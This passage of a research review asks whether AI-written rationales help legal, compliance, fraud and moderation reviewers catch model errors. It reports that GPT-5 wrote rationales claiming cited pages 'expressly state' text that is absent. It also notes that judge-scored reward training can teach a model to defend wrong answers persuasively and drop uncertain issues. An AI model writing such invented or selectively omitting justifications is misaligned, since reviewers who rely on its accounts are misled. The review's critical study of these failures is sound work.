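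*Explainable Product Classification Model*, a project page from the Institute for Basic Science, the Korean research institute behind the tool, quotes four favourable comments from officers. One officer wrote that the model "gave suggestions that I could have missed", and another that it helped them decide quickly. A third appreciated getting a rough idea of the final decision.

The developers selected these four opinions, all of which praise the suggestions. None mentions the supporting text or a case where it exposed a wrong code. Getting a rough idea of the decision in advance helps an officer when the idea is right, but a wrong suggestion could sway the officer in the same way.

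### Ratings of food-safety specifications

In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into test scenarios for software. Each scenario states a situation, an event and the result the law requires. Ten people each rated 12 of the resulting specifications, and every specification received two ratings.

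On a five-point scale, the top two categories received 95% of the ratings for relevance, 94.2% for completeness, 100% for clarity and 91.7% for time savings. The time-savings ratings were only impressions, as nobody timed the raters.

The raters were students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to final-year doctoral candidates. They had to know how to write software tests but didn't need to know any food law. They rated specifications, with no rationales involved, so the study measured opinions about a related task. It is still useful here because it shows how much raters can miss when they give high ratings.

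One of the provisions defines liquid, frozen and dried whole egg. These products must meet the standard in section B.22.034 of the Food and Drug Regulations and stay within limits for egg solids, water and bacteria. The paper prints both models' specifications for this provision. Both test the numerical limits, but neither has a scenario that tests compliance with the section B.22.034 standard. Claude's version mentions that standard in its introduction, which makes the gap easy to overlook. Hassani and colleagues use the example to make a different point, that Llama's scenarios mix several purposes.

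The raters did notice some omissions and invented details elsewhere, and Hassani and colleagues conclude that people must review the output systematically. But reviewers need to find out which specifications are wrong, and an average rating doesn't identify them. Suppose that 10 of 100 suggestions are wrong and that raters give high marks to 94 of the 100 rationales. The six low-rated rationales might all belong to wrong suggestions, or none of them might. Even if all six do, the other four wrong suggestions have rationales that the raters liked.

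### Ratings of rationales in security profiling and Indian law

*Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling*, the Ukrainian paper in which a model drafts a security profile for experts to approve, includes ratings of the rationales. Three models each received a description of the same fictional information system and a baseline set of security controls. For each control, the model had to keep it, tighten it, strengthen it with extra measures or replace it with an equivalent, and give a rationale. Cybersecurity compliance experts then assessed the drafts.

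| Model | Quality of rationales | Decisions that matched expert judgment | Controls that needed only minor edits | Rate of invented details where the system description had gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 60% | 25% | 43% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | Above medium | 65% | 28% | 25% |

The experts rated Gemini's rationales highest, although 40% of its decisions did not directly match their own. ChatGPT's decisions matched more often, and it invented fewer details. A company choosing between the two models by the quality of their rationales would have picked the one with less accurate decisions.

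This is one test with one invented system, so the order could easily change in another. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or whether they made their own decisions before reading the drafts. The second omission matters because Schroeder and colleagues found that a model scores much better against people who have already seen its suggestions. The percentages describe the models' decisions, and the test didn't measure how well the experts caught wrong ones, with or without the rationales.

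The wording of the rating question can also hide errors. *PROSLEX* (2026) is a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case. Legal experts read the statutes predicted by several language models and the models' explanations, then rated from 0 to 4 how well each explanation fitted the predicted statute. They gave the top mark to 47 of GPT-4's explanations and rated none of them 0 or 1. They gave Llama 3.1 the top mark 38 times and a 0 ten times, including some cases where it had produced no explanation.

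An explanation can fit a prediction perfectly even when the prediction is wrong. The broker's rationale concludes that the control "fully satisfies" the provision, and the suggestion marks the provision as fully covered, so the rationale would deserve a high mark on a question about how well the two fit.

Even asking whether the rationale justifies the answer may not help much, since the non-specialists in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated the reasons for right and wrong answers almost equally. Legal experts would presumably do better, but a study can show this only if it includes suggestions known to be wrong and reports the ratings for those separately.

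### Checking court files against statutory requirements

A recent experiment measured both decisions and time on a task much like compliance review. When somebody doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check that the plaintiff's papers meet more than a dozen statutory requirements.

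In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct before the court granted the judgment.

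They then built an assistant that checks each case against seven requirements. One requirement is that the complaint states the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration supports that date, and the company sued within four years of it. The assistant picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and uses them to write a recommendation with a short explanation. It also highlights the quotations in the original documents so the reviewer can check them.

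In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, and both differences were highly significant. The gains were largest for requirements that take a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. This fits the maze experiments, in which the highlighted path helped only when the maze was hard to solve unaided. The results are more favorable to model assistance than most of the evidence so far, and the participants had legal training and access to the case file.

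However, the study compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had no AI. The assistant provided a recommendation, an explanation and highlighted quotations together, so the gain could have come from any of them. A tool that highlighted the right page without giving reasons might have helped just as much.

Average accuracy has the same weakness here as it did for Reviewer B. The papers in the audited cases met most of the requirements, so if the students' cases were similar, the average is a poor measure of how often the students caught unmet requirements.

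Quotations also support some recommendations better than others. The assistant can highlight the line in a declaration that confirms the payment date, or quote both documents when two contradict each other. But if it reports that no declaration confirms the debtor's address, there may be nothing to highlight, and the reviewer has to search the file or trust the assistant. Missing links are a larger version of this problem, and no rationale can reveal them.

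Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because the students had more time and resources than court staff. That seems reasonable for speed and overall accuracy, since a rushed reviewer has more to gain from help with searching, but it may not hold for over-reliance. An attorney with four minutes to check a dozen requirements has about 20 seconds for each, and might well accept the recommendation without looking at the quotation.

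### With and without the rationale

The most useful evidence would be a randomised trial in which specialists review the same suggestions with and without rationales while the source text is open. None of the results described here comes from such a trial. The results also don't cover checks under the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) or statutory coding, in which public health researchers, who call it "legal mapping", record what the laws of different places require.

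There is also little evidence on decisions about contracts and similar documents. Worledge and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four intellectual property lawyers used a specially trained model to check whether dataset licences allowed a given use. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the study did not quantify any change in their accuracy.

A 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues also summarise, separated the effects of highlighting and summaries, which AI tools often combine. It tested 206 law students on legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Highlighting by an AI system cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality. A summary is not a rationale, because it doesn't defend a conclusion, but the result fits what Irons and colleagues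 found with retrieved passages. It also makes it more plausible that the highlighted quotations produced much of the effect in the court trial.

Some evidence also favours written explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, to compare people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw a language model's explanation. With the explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. The explanations therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and didn't just make them accept more answers, although people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones.

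LSAT questions, though, are largely self-contained, like the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study. A careful reader can therefore test an explanation without looking anything up, whereas the broker's reviewer has to consult other sources.

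## What do studies of fraud analysts, content moderators and document reviewers show?

Most of the participants described so far were students or people recruited online. Fraud analysts, content moderators and document reviewers are more like compliance reviewers, because their job is to judge many cases against a rule or standard. Researchers have tested analysts and moderators with and without explanations, but the evidence on document review is more indirect.

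### Fraud analysts and risk scores

At one large online retailer, a model scores each card payment for fraud risk. It approves the safest payments and declines the riskiest, and human analysts decide the uncertain ones. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts real payments from this uncertain group. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the payment history. In the second stage, they also saw the model's risk score.

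In the third stage they also saw an explanation of the score. It listed the six details that had affected the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The researchers compared three standard methods of producing these lists. The lists contain no written rationale or argument that a payment is fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
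|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 25.6% to 31.1% | 10.1% to 12.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was significant only by a looser standard than usual (p = 0.08). Half of the payments were fraudulent, so analysts who saw the score were about as accurate as random guessing. Adding explanations seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was significant.

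In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that 50% were fraudulent, while the new experiment kept the real rate of about 15%. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. Two new conditions showed fake explanations. One used random details, and the other used irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

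The main measure also changed, from accuracy to the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through the analysts' mistakes. The researchers estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, while a wrongly blocked sale costs 0.8 times its value because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
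|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and real explanation | 9.7% to 11.6% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 38.4% to 40.5% | 8.0% to 12.1% | 57.7 to 67.3 |
| Details, score and fake explanation | 9.0% to 9.7% | 81.2% to 82.7% | 29.9% to 38.7% | 9.5% to 10.0% | 56.3 to 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly change accuracy, fraud caught or revenue lost.

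### Why the second fraud study reached a different conclusion

The two experiments found opposite effects for the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Their results for explanations were closer than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions drastically different from the earlier ones. They say the first study found that explanations significantly increased accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant gain over the score alone. So neither experiment gives good evidence that the explanations helped.

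The fraud rate probably explains much of the reversal, because analysts used to approving most payments will make a lot of mistakes when half are fraudulent. But several parts of the design changed at once, and the analysts had more practice by the second experiment, so it's impossible to say how much the fraud rate contributed. Its likely effect is also a reason to be cautious about the experiments with lay participants, in many of which 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong.

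At the real fraud rate, accuracy has the same weakness as it did for Reviewer A. Someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, which beats the analysts in every condition. LIME, one of the three explanation methods, produced both the highest accuracy (83.2%) and the highest loss of revenue (11.6%). Its figures imply about 92 missed frauds and 68 wrongly blocked sales per 1,000 payments, compared with 76 and 102 for the score alone. Analysts made fewer mistakes overall with LIME but missed more frauds, which are the more expensive mistake, though the differences may be due to chance.

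Most of the time saved by the score may come from analysts escalating fewer payments. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts saw the score. If the published averages include those ten minutes, as the method implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. A compliance tool could save time in the same way, by making reviewers less likely to consult a specialist. Whether that is good depends on how many of the skipped consultations would have exposed an error.

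Explanations made the analysts more confident without improving their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. With fake explanations they were less confident and thought much less of the information, so they could tell nonsensical explanations from sensible ones, but they performed about as well with either.

The order of the conditions makes some of these results hard to interpret. All three analysts saw the payment details first, then the score, then the real explanations, and finally the fake ones. They approved 72% of payments in the first stage and about 86% in the last conditions. Habit or fatigue could therefore be why they caught a smaller share of the fraud when they had explanations.

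This experiment also has no false acceptance rate to compare with the others. The model's output for these payments was uncertain and didn't include a recommended decision, so the analysts had no suggestion to accept or reject.

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts said they had used the explanations differently. One used them to decide where to look, as long as they fitted with experience. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense and got much faster. The third read them carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, as Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability would predict.

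### Content moderators and a written policy

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's written policy, which is a lot like deciding whether a control falls under a provision. For *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each moderator judged 2,400 text posts, 800 in each of three conditions.

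In one condition, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke (a "generic explanation"). In the third, they saw a "structured explanation", which highlighted the words in the post that matched each element of a rule, such as the group under attack and the dehumanising comparison.

About 80% of the posts broke the policy and came with a correct explanation. Another 10% broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation. The last 10% didn't break the policy, so the suggestion that they did was wrong. The explanations came from human annotators because the best available model was too unreliable, and the researchers edited some to make them wrong.

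Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Showing the policy rule saved no time. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with structured explanations, 13 showed no clear change, and three were slower. Those three had all started with structured explanations, when they were probably still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

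Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on posts with a wrong explanation or posts that broke no rule. The posts that broke no rule are the best test of over-reliance. The moderators made about 2,000 judgments of them in each condition, so the experiment would probably have revealed a large rise in false acceptances, though not a small one. (The reference labels came from crowdworkers, so some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.)

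This is encouraging, but the moderators had two advantages over most compliance reviewers. First, they could see the whole post. The researchers made some explanations wrong by removing the highlight from words that rejected an insult, so that a post condemning the insult looked like an attack. The broker's rationale has a similar fault, because it leaves out "any individual". But a moderator can still read the unhighlighted words in the post, while the broker's reviewer has to open the regulation to find the missing ones.

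The second advantage is that the moderators knew their policy well, which probably also explains why the rule text didn't help. Only 8% said they used the rule text consistently, while 80% looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. 60% used the structured explanations consistently, and 84% preferred them. A reviewer working with a new law might benefit more from seeing the rule.

Calabrese and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which wrong explanations written by GPT-3 could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. The explanations were prose and the participants were not professionals, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

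### Passages and full documents in legal review

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within the demand. Companies may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and files, so for more than a decade they have used software that suggests which ones are responsive.

Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, tried to explain these suggestions by picking out the passage that seemed most responsive. They call such passages rationales, although the passages contain no argument. The researchers used 23,791 documents from a finished case in which lawyers had highlighted the words that made each document responsive. They split the documents into overlapping 50-word passages and had a model score each one. The top-scoring passage overlapped with the lawyer's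 highlight in 48% of documents, and at least one of the top five did in 79%.

That model had trained on other highlights by the lawyers, and most companies don't have such highlights. A model trained only on whole documents matched 44% of the highlights with its top passage. In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) required a larger overlap in the same case, and the figure fell to 35%.

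Chhatwal and colleagues estimate that a lawyer who read only the top four passages could skip 720 to 845 of the 970 words in an average responsive document, but they didn't test this with lawyers. The passage test also used only responsive documents. A document that software wrongly flags has a top-scoring passage too, and neither study shows whether a lawyer who read only that passage would reject the document. Some of the researchers work for Ankura, a consultancy that put the method into its own review product, so independent tests would be useful.

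Mahoney and colleagues found that passages, unlike ordinary rationales, can help identify relevant documents that a model scores low overall. They trained a model to find emails about protecting manatees among the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. The model gave one relevant email chain only 35 out of 100 because most of the chain was about administrative matters, but it gave a single passage in the chain 87. Scoring each passage separately might help a compliance tool find links that it would otherwise miss, although this is a single example.

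In *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang (2019) tested whether people can judge documents from passages alone. The 50 participants, recruited mainly through student mailing lists, judged newspaper articles rather than legal files. They had an hour per topic to find relevant articles in an archive of 1.8 million. The software repeatedly picked the article it rated most likely to be relevant, then learned from the participant's judgment. One version showed only the most promising paragraph, while another also let people open the full article.

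| | Paragraph only | Paragraph, with full article available |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgment | 22.7 s | 56.8 s |
| Articles people accepted in an hour | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Of these, articles that official assessors also accepted | 42.3 | 26.5 |

Working from a paragraph was much faster and didn't seem to make people accept more irrelevant articles. When Zhang compared equal numbers of accepted articles, the official assessors agreed with 52% of them in the paragraph version and 53% in the other. The true figures are probably higher, because Zhang counted articles as irrelevant if the assessors hadn't looked at them. These results don't show how many relevant articles people rejected because the paragraph left out the important part.

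In *A System for Efficient High-Recall Retrieval*, Abualsaud, Ghelani and colleagues (2018) report that most participants in the same experiment nevertheless wanted more freedom than the fastest version gave them. A company that lets its reviewers choose their screen might therefore end up with a slower one.

Passages work well here partly because the task counts an article as relevant if any part of it is relevant, so one good paragraph can be enough. One passage can also be enough to show that a document is responsive, or to confirm a mapping that records only that a control relates to a provision. But a single passage can rarely confirm that a control "fully" satisfies a provision.

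### Generative AI in document review

Law firms now use language models for this work too. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, found 88% of the responsive documents, while a team of junior lawyers using older software found 64%. In an article published by Conventus Law, Redgrave explains that a responsive document had to contain evidence related to legal compliance, not just mention opioids or sales. That makes the task closer to regulatory mapping than a search by topic would be.

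*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argues that the two figures aren't comparable because the older process counted a document as found only if a junior lawyer also judged it responsive, while the aiR process treated the tool's decision as final. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both, aiR's figure fell from 88% to 59.5%, below the older software's 64%.

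If we take a senior expert's decisions as correct, the junior lawyers would have rejected about a third of the responsive documents that aiR found. But they made their decisions in a separate process, so we don't know what they would have decided after seeing aiR's suggestions, with or without rationales.

The comparison therefore can't be used to calculate an overturn rate, the share of a tool's decisions that reviewers reverse. An overturn rate would have the same weakness as an acceptance rate anyway. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in review hours, but this is a seller's figure and doesn't measure how well people catch the tool's mistakes.

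### Does expertise reduce over-reliance?

None of these studies gave experts and novices the same task, so none compares them directly. The study of content moderators provides the best evidence that professionals can resist wrong explanations. The evidence from fraud analysts is more mixed. In the first experiment, analysts were worse at telling fraud from legitimate payments when they saw the model's score. The gap between the share of fraud they caught and the share of legitimate payments they blocked fell from 20 percentage points to 5. In the second experiment, the score did not cause similar harm. Professionals may be able to disregard a poor explanation but still be influenced by a score.

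Some apparent over-reliance may also be disagreement about the right answer, which was common among the legal annotators in AIReg-Bench. In the Redgrave data, the senior expert rejected 61% of the documents the junior lawyers accepted, and the junior lawyers rejected 34% of those the expert accepted. Cormack and Grossman point out that this much disagreement is normal in document review, and that the same expert can judge a document differently on a second reading.

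Experienced reviewers ignore some explanations but may still read them when a case is hard. An average over all cases could then hide a problem in the hard ones, which often matter most in compliance work. Suppose a moderator reads the explanation for only one post in ten, and a wrong explanation persuades the moderator in an extra 20% of those cases. The overall false acceptance rate would rise by just 2 percentage points, which the Snapchat experiment could easily have missed.

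Professionals also use a tool more for tasks it does well. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports that lawyers commonly use software to find responsive documents but often still check by hand for privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice, because software has been less effective at finding those. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing where the tool is weak, which reviewers new to a mapping tool won't yet know.

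Explanations and passages produced measured gains in reviewers' speed but not in the number of errors they caught, much as with the Korean customs officers. The largest gain was among Zhang's participants, who were mostly students. Explanations did not make the fraud analysts faster or help them catch more errors.

### What carries over to written rationales

Written rationales could still help analysts even though the fraud explanations failed. Those explanations only listed six details that moved a score, while a written rationale can connect the details to a rule and give the analyst a conclusion to test. Prose can also persuade in ways that a list can't, so the analysts' indifference to fake explanations is poor evidence that experts would ignore a fluent but wrong paragraph.

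The moderators' resistance to wrong highlights may not extend to rationales either, because a rationale may paraphrase a provision that isn't on the screen. Highlights also have problems in longer legal texts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), the experts disagreed with the passages software extracted to explain the classification of European Court of Human Rights cases.

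Other findings are more likely to apply to prose rationales. A rationale that mostly restates a rule will probably be of little help to a reviewer who already knows it. Rationales may also make experts more confident without making them more accurate, as the lists did for the fraud analysts and written reasons did for the lay participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Rationales are also likely to add reading time when people review compliance and legal mappings. The lists added 6 to 16 seconds per payment, though each had only six entries, and a paragraph about a legal provision takes longer to read.

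## How often are the stated reasons correct, grounded and faithful?

Researchers have not measured an overall rate of bad rationales, partly because a rationale can be wrong in several ways that need different tests. Reviewers can easily find some faults by checking the source text, but that check cannot reveal others.

### Four ways a rationale can fail

A correct suggestion can come with a faulty reason. Korean law lets creditors cancel a deal that puts a debtor's assets out of their reach, if three conditions hold. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model correctly concluded that a debtor's deal with one favoured creditor was fraudulent in this sense, but discussed only one of the three conditions.

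A wrong suggestion can come with a plausible reason. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) show the research tool Lexis+ AI applying the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that describes the old test and that no court had overturned, so a quick check of the link would have reassured a reviewer.

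A rationale can also cite a real source that doesn't support it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces part of a court filing that quotes *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* as holding that a lawyer's "duty to supervise is nondelegable". The decision exists and the citation is accurate, but the quoted words do not appear in the decision.

Finally, the stated reason may have played no part in the answer. Suppose someone at the mortgage broker has typed "probably 314.4(c)(5)" next to a control, and the model picks that provision because of the note. Its rationale discusses authentication factors and doesn't mention the note. Everything in the rationale may be true, but if the note had named another provision, the model might have picked and justified that one. A reviewer couldn't discover this by reading the control and the regulation.

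### Citations that don't support the claim

The best-known figures on legal grounding come from a study by Magesh and colleagues, later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They asked three commercial research tools and GPT-4 just over 200 legal questions, then checked the answers by hand.

The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and refused, then checked the sources of the correct ones. A correct answer was grounded if valid references backed its key claims, ungrounded if it cited nothing, and "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it. Their example of a misgrounded answer correctly says that the Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

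The three commercial tools, as they were in early 2024, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so these rates don't measure bad citations alone. Lexis+ AI gave correct, grounded answers to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%.

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided.

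Newer studies mostly ask whether models can detect bad citations, not how often they produce them. Verma's test is still close to what a mapping tool does. A model received a passage of legal text and the page it cited, decided whether the page supported the passage, and wrote a rationale. Verma took about 2,750 real citations and corrupted some of them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. These are some of the results for court opinions:

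| Model | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

The models almost always detected a citation to an unrelated case but missed roughly half of the wrong pages. They did better on lawyers' briefs, detecting 52% to 83% of wrong pages. A wrong page usually comes from the same dispute and uses the same vocabulary, and the models tended to treat that overlap as support. The broker's model made a similar mistake when it treated a provision on the right topic as fully satisfied.

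Verma also examined the rationales GPT-5 wrote when it accepted a wrong page. In about two thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. In one example, the passage quotes a securities case on reading statements in context, but the page supplied is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation about context that isn't on the page. If the two-thirds share holds for court opinions, GPT-5 wrote a rationale with invented support for about 30 of every 100 wrong pages.

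A reviewer who looks for the words on the cited page will catch these errors quickly, and a plain text search could catch many of them automatically. Most of the passages contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. All 14 model configurations caught more wrong pages, but they also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical but not more selective. That seems too pessimistic. Subtracting the share of valid citations flagged from the share of wrong pages caught gives the same crude measure of discrimination as before, and it rose for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 32 points to 46. (A model that starts out too lenient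 can gain on this measure just by becoming stricter, so the improvement may be partly that.)

Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the pages labeled "wrong" may have supported the claim. The test also leaves out statutes and regulations, which most compliance mappings cite.

Other benchmarks give quite different figures. In Demir and Canbaz (2026), *When Citations Mislead?*, models judged whether opinions of New York's highest court supported, contradicted or didn't address 3,396 short claims. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. But even when given the full opinion, models marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. That matters for mapping, because an overstated rationale often goes beyond the provision without contradicting it.

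Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. Those two figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were right, so a reviewer would spend more time on false alarms than on real errors.

An accurate quotation can still be irrelevant. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, therefore judges separately whether a cited authority exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies. A rationale that quoted the Safeguards Rule's small-company exemption accurately, but used it to excuse the broker from multi-factor authentication, would fail only the test of whether the authority applies.

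### Checking legal reasoning issue by issue

Citations are only part of a legal argument. Lee, On and colleagues tested whether models identify the right issues and resolve them correctly, using LEGIT, a dataset they built from about 24,000 Korean court judgments.

A language model turned each judgment into a tree. What the plaintiff wants is at the top, and the issues the court had to settle are below it. In one case, a family sued an insurer after a death. To win, the family had to show that the policy covered the death, which required an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depended on whether the person had choked or had collapsed from an existing illness.

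Each tree then serves as a marking scheme. A model reads the facts, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. It gets 5 points for a correct prediction, up to 2 for mentioning the issues in the tree, and up to 3 for resolving them as the court did. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with an average of 5.71 out of 10.

In the insurance case, one model missed all three conditions. Another, OpenAI's o3, considered whether the death was external but wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. Both kinds of mistake often led to wrong conclusions on the issues above them in the tree.

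In LEGIT, two groups of licensed lawyers independently marked answers to 44 problems, covering 300 issues, and their scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87). The annotators in AIReg-Bench agreed much less, but they had to judge compliance with a new law for themselves, while the LEGIT lawyers compared answers with what a court had already decided. People may find it much easier to agree on whether a rationale is right when the marking scheme is as specific as LEGIT's.

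The GPT and Gemini models agreed less closely with the lawyers (0.62 to 0.74). Lee, On and colleagues examined one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, closely and found that its marks were too high because it treated similar but distinct legal concepts as the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash also marked the main test, so the 5.71 is probably slightly too high. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

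Lee, On and colleagues also tried to improve a small model. Giving it relevant laws and past cases helped it mention more issues and resolve more of them correctly. Training it with LEGIT scores as a reward made its conclusions more accurate, but it mentioned fewer issues. The researchers suggest it learned to avoid uncertain ones. If a mapping tool learned the same habit, its rationales might contain fewer errors but also fewer of the exceptions and doubtful points that a reviewer most needs to see.

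LEGIT doesn't test whether the citations are accurate, and predicting a judgment is a longer task than mapping a control.

### Training a model to write compliance rationales

In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, CALLM, to write rationales that compliance staff can check. Australia's Modern Slavery Act requires larger companies to publish statements about forced labour in their operations and supply chains. CALLM reads a sentence from one of these statements, decides whether it meets a given reporting criterion, and gives reasons.

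The researchers started with a short set of rules for each of nine criteria, which experts had drawn up from the Act. For the approval criterion, the rules require the company's principal governing body, usually its board, to approve the statement. A committee can't approve it instead, and the wording "considered by the board" isn't enough. A statement that covers several companies needs approval from each company's board or from the board of a parent that controls them. If neither is practicable, one board can approve it with an explanation.

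During training, CALLM wrote four answers to each example, each with a rationale and a yes or no. A second language model, the judge, then scored every rationale from 0 to 1 against the rules. The judge looked at accuracy, clarity, fidelity to the rules, consistency, use of evidence, and signs that the model had checked its own work. The full reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tags}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{judge}}$$

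The first two terms reward the right layout, the third is 1 if the yes-or-no answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the last is the judge's score. The training method compared the four answers and made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps without the judge, then for another 5,000 with it.

Each term is at most 1, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one with the same layout. But if all four answers are wrong, the reward favours the one whose rationale the judge rates highest, so training could make the model better at defending wrong answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the method can reinforce bad habits when every answer in a group is weak.

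The judge may also lack access to the company's statement. The paper's formula lists only the rules, the rationale and the answer as the judge's inputs. Without the statement, the judge can't check whether the rationale describes it accurately.

In one example that the paper presents as a success, a company wrote that its compliance officer investigates violations of its code of conduct and can order disciplinary action, including dismissal. CALLM answered that this counts as describing remediation, matching the reference label. The judge gave its rationale a score of 0.9, although the rationale presents the passage as describing action on modern slavery cases, which the printed extract doesn't mention.

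The paper's example of a failure is doubtful in a different way. A statement reported that "the boards of the three reporting entities" had approved it, and CALLM answered yes. The reference label is no, and the judge objected that "boards" was ambiguous. But the rules explicitly accept approval by each company's board, so CALLM may well have been right. A plausible rationale for an answer marked wrong is sometimes a sign that the reference label is wrong.

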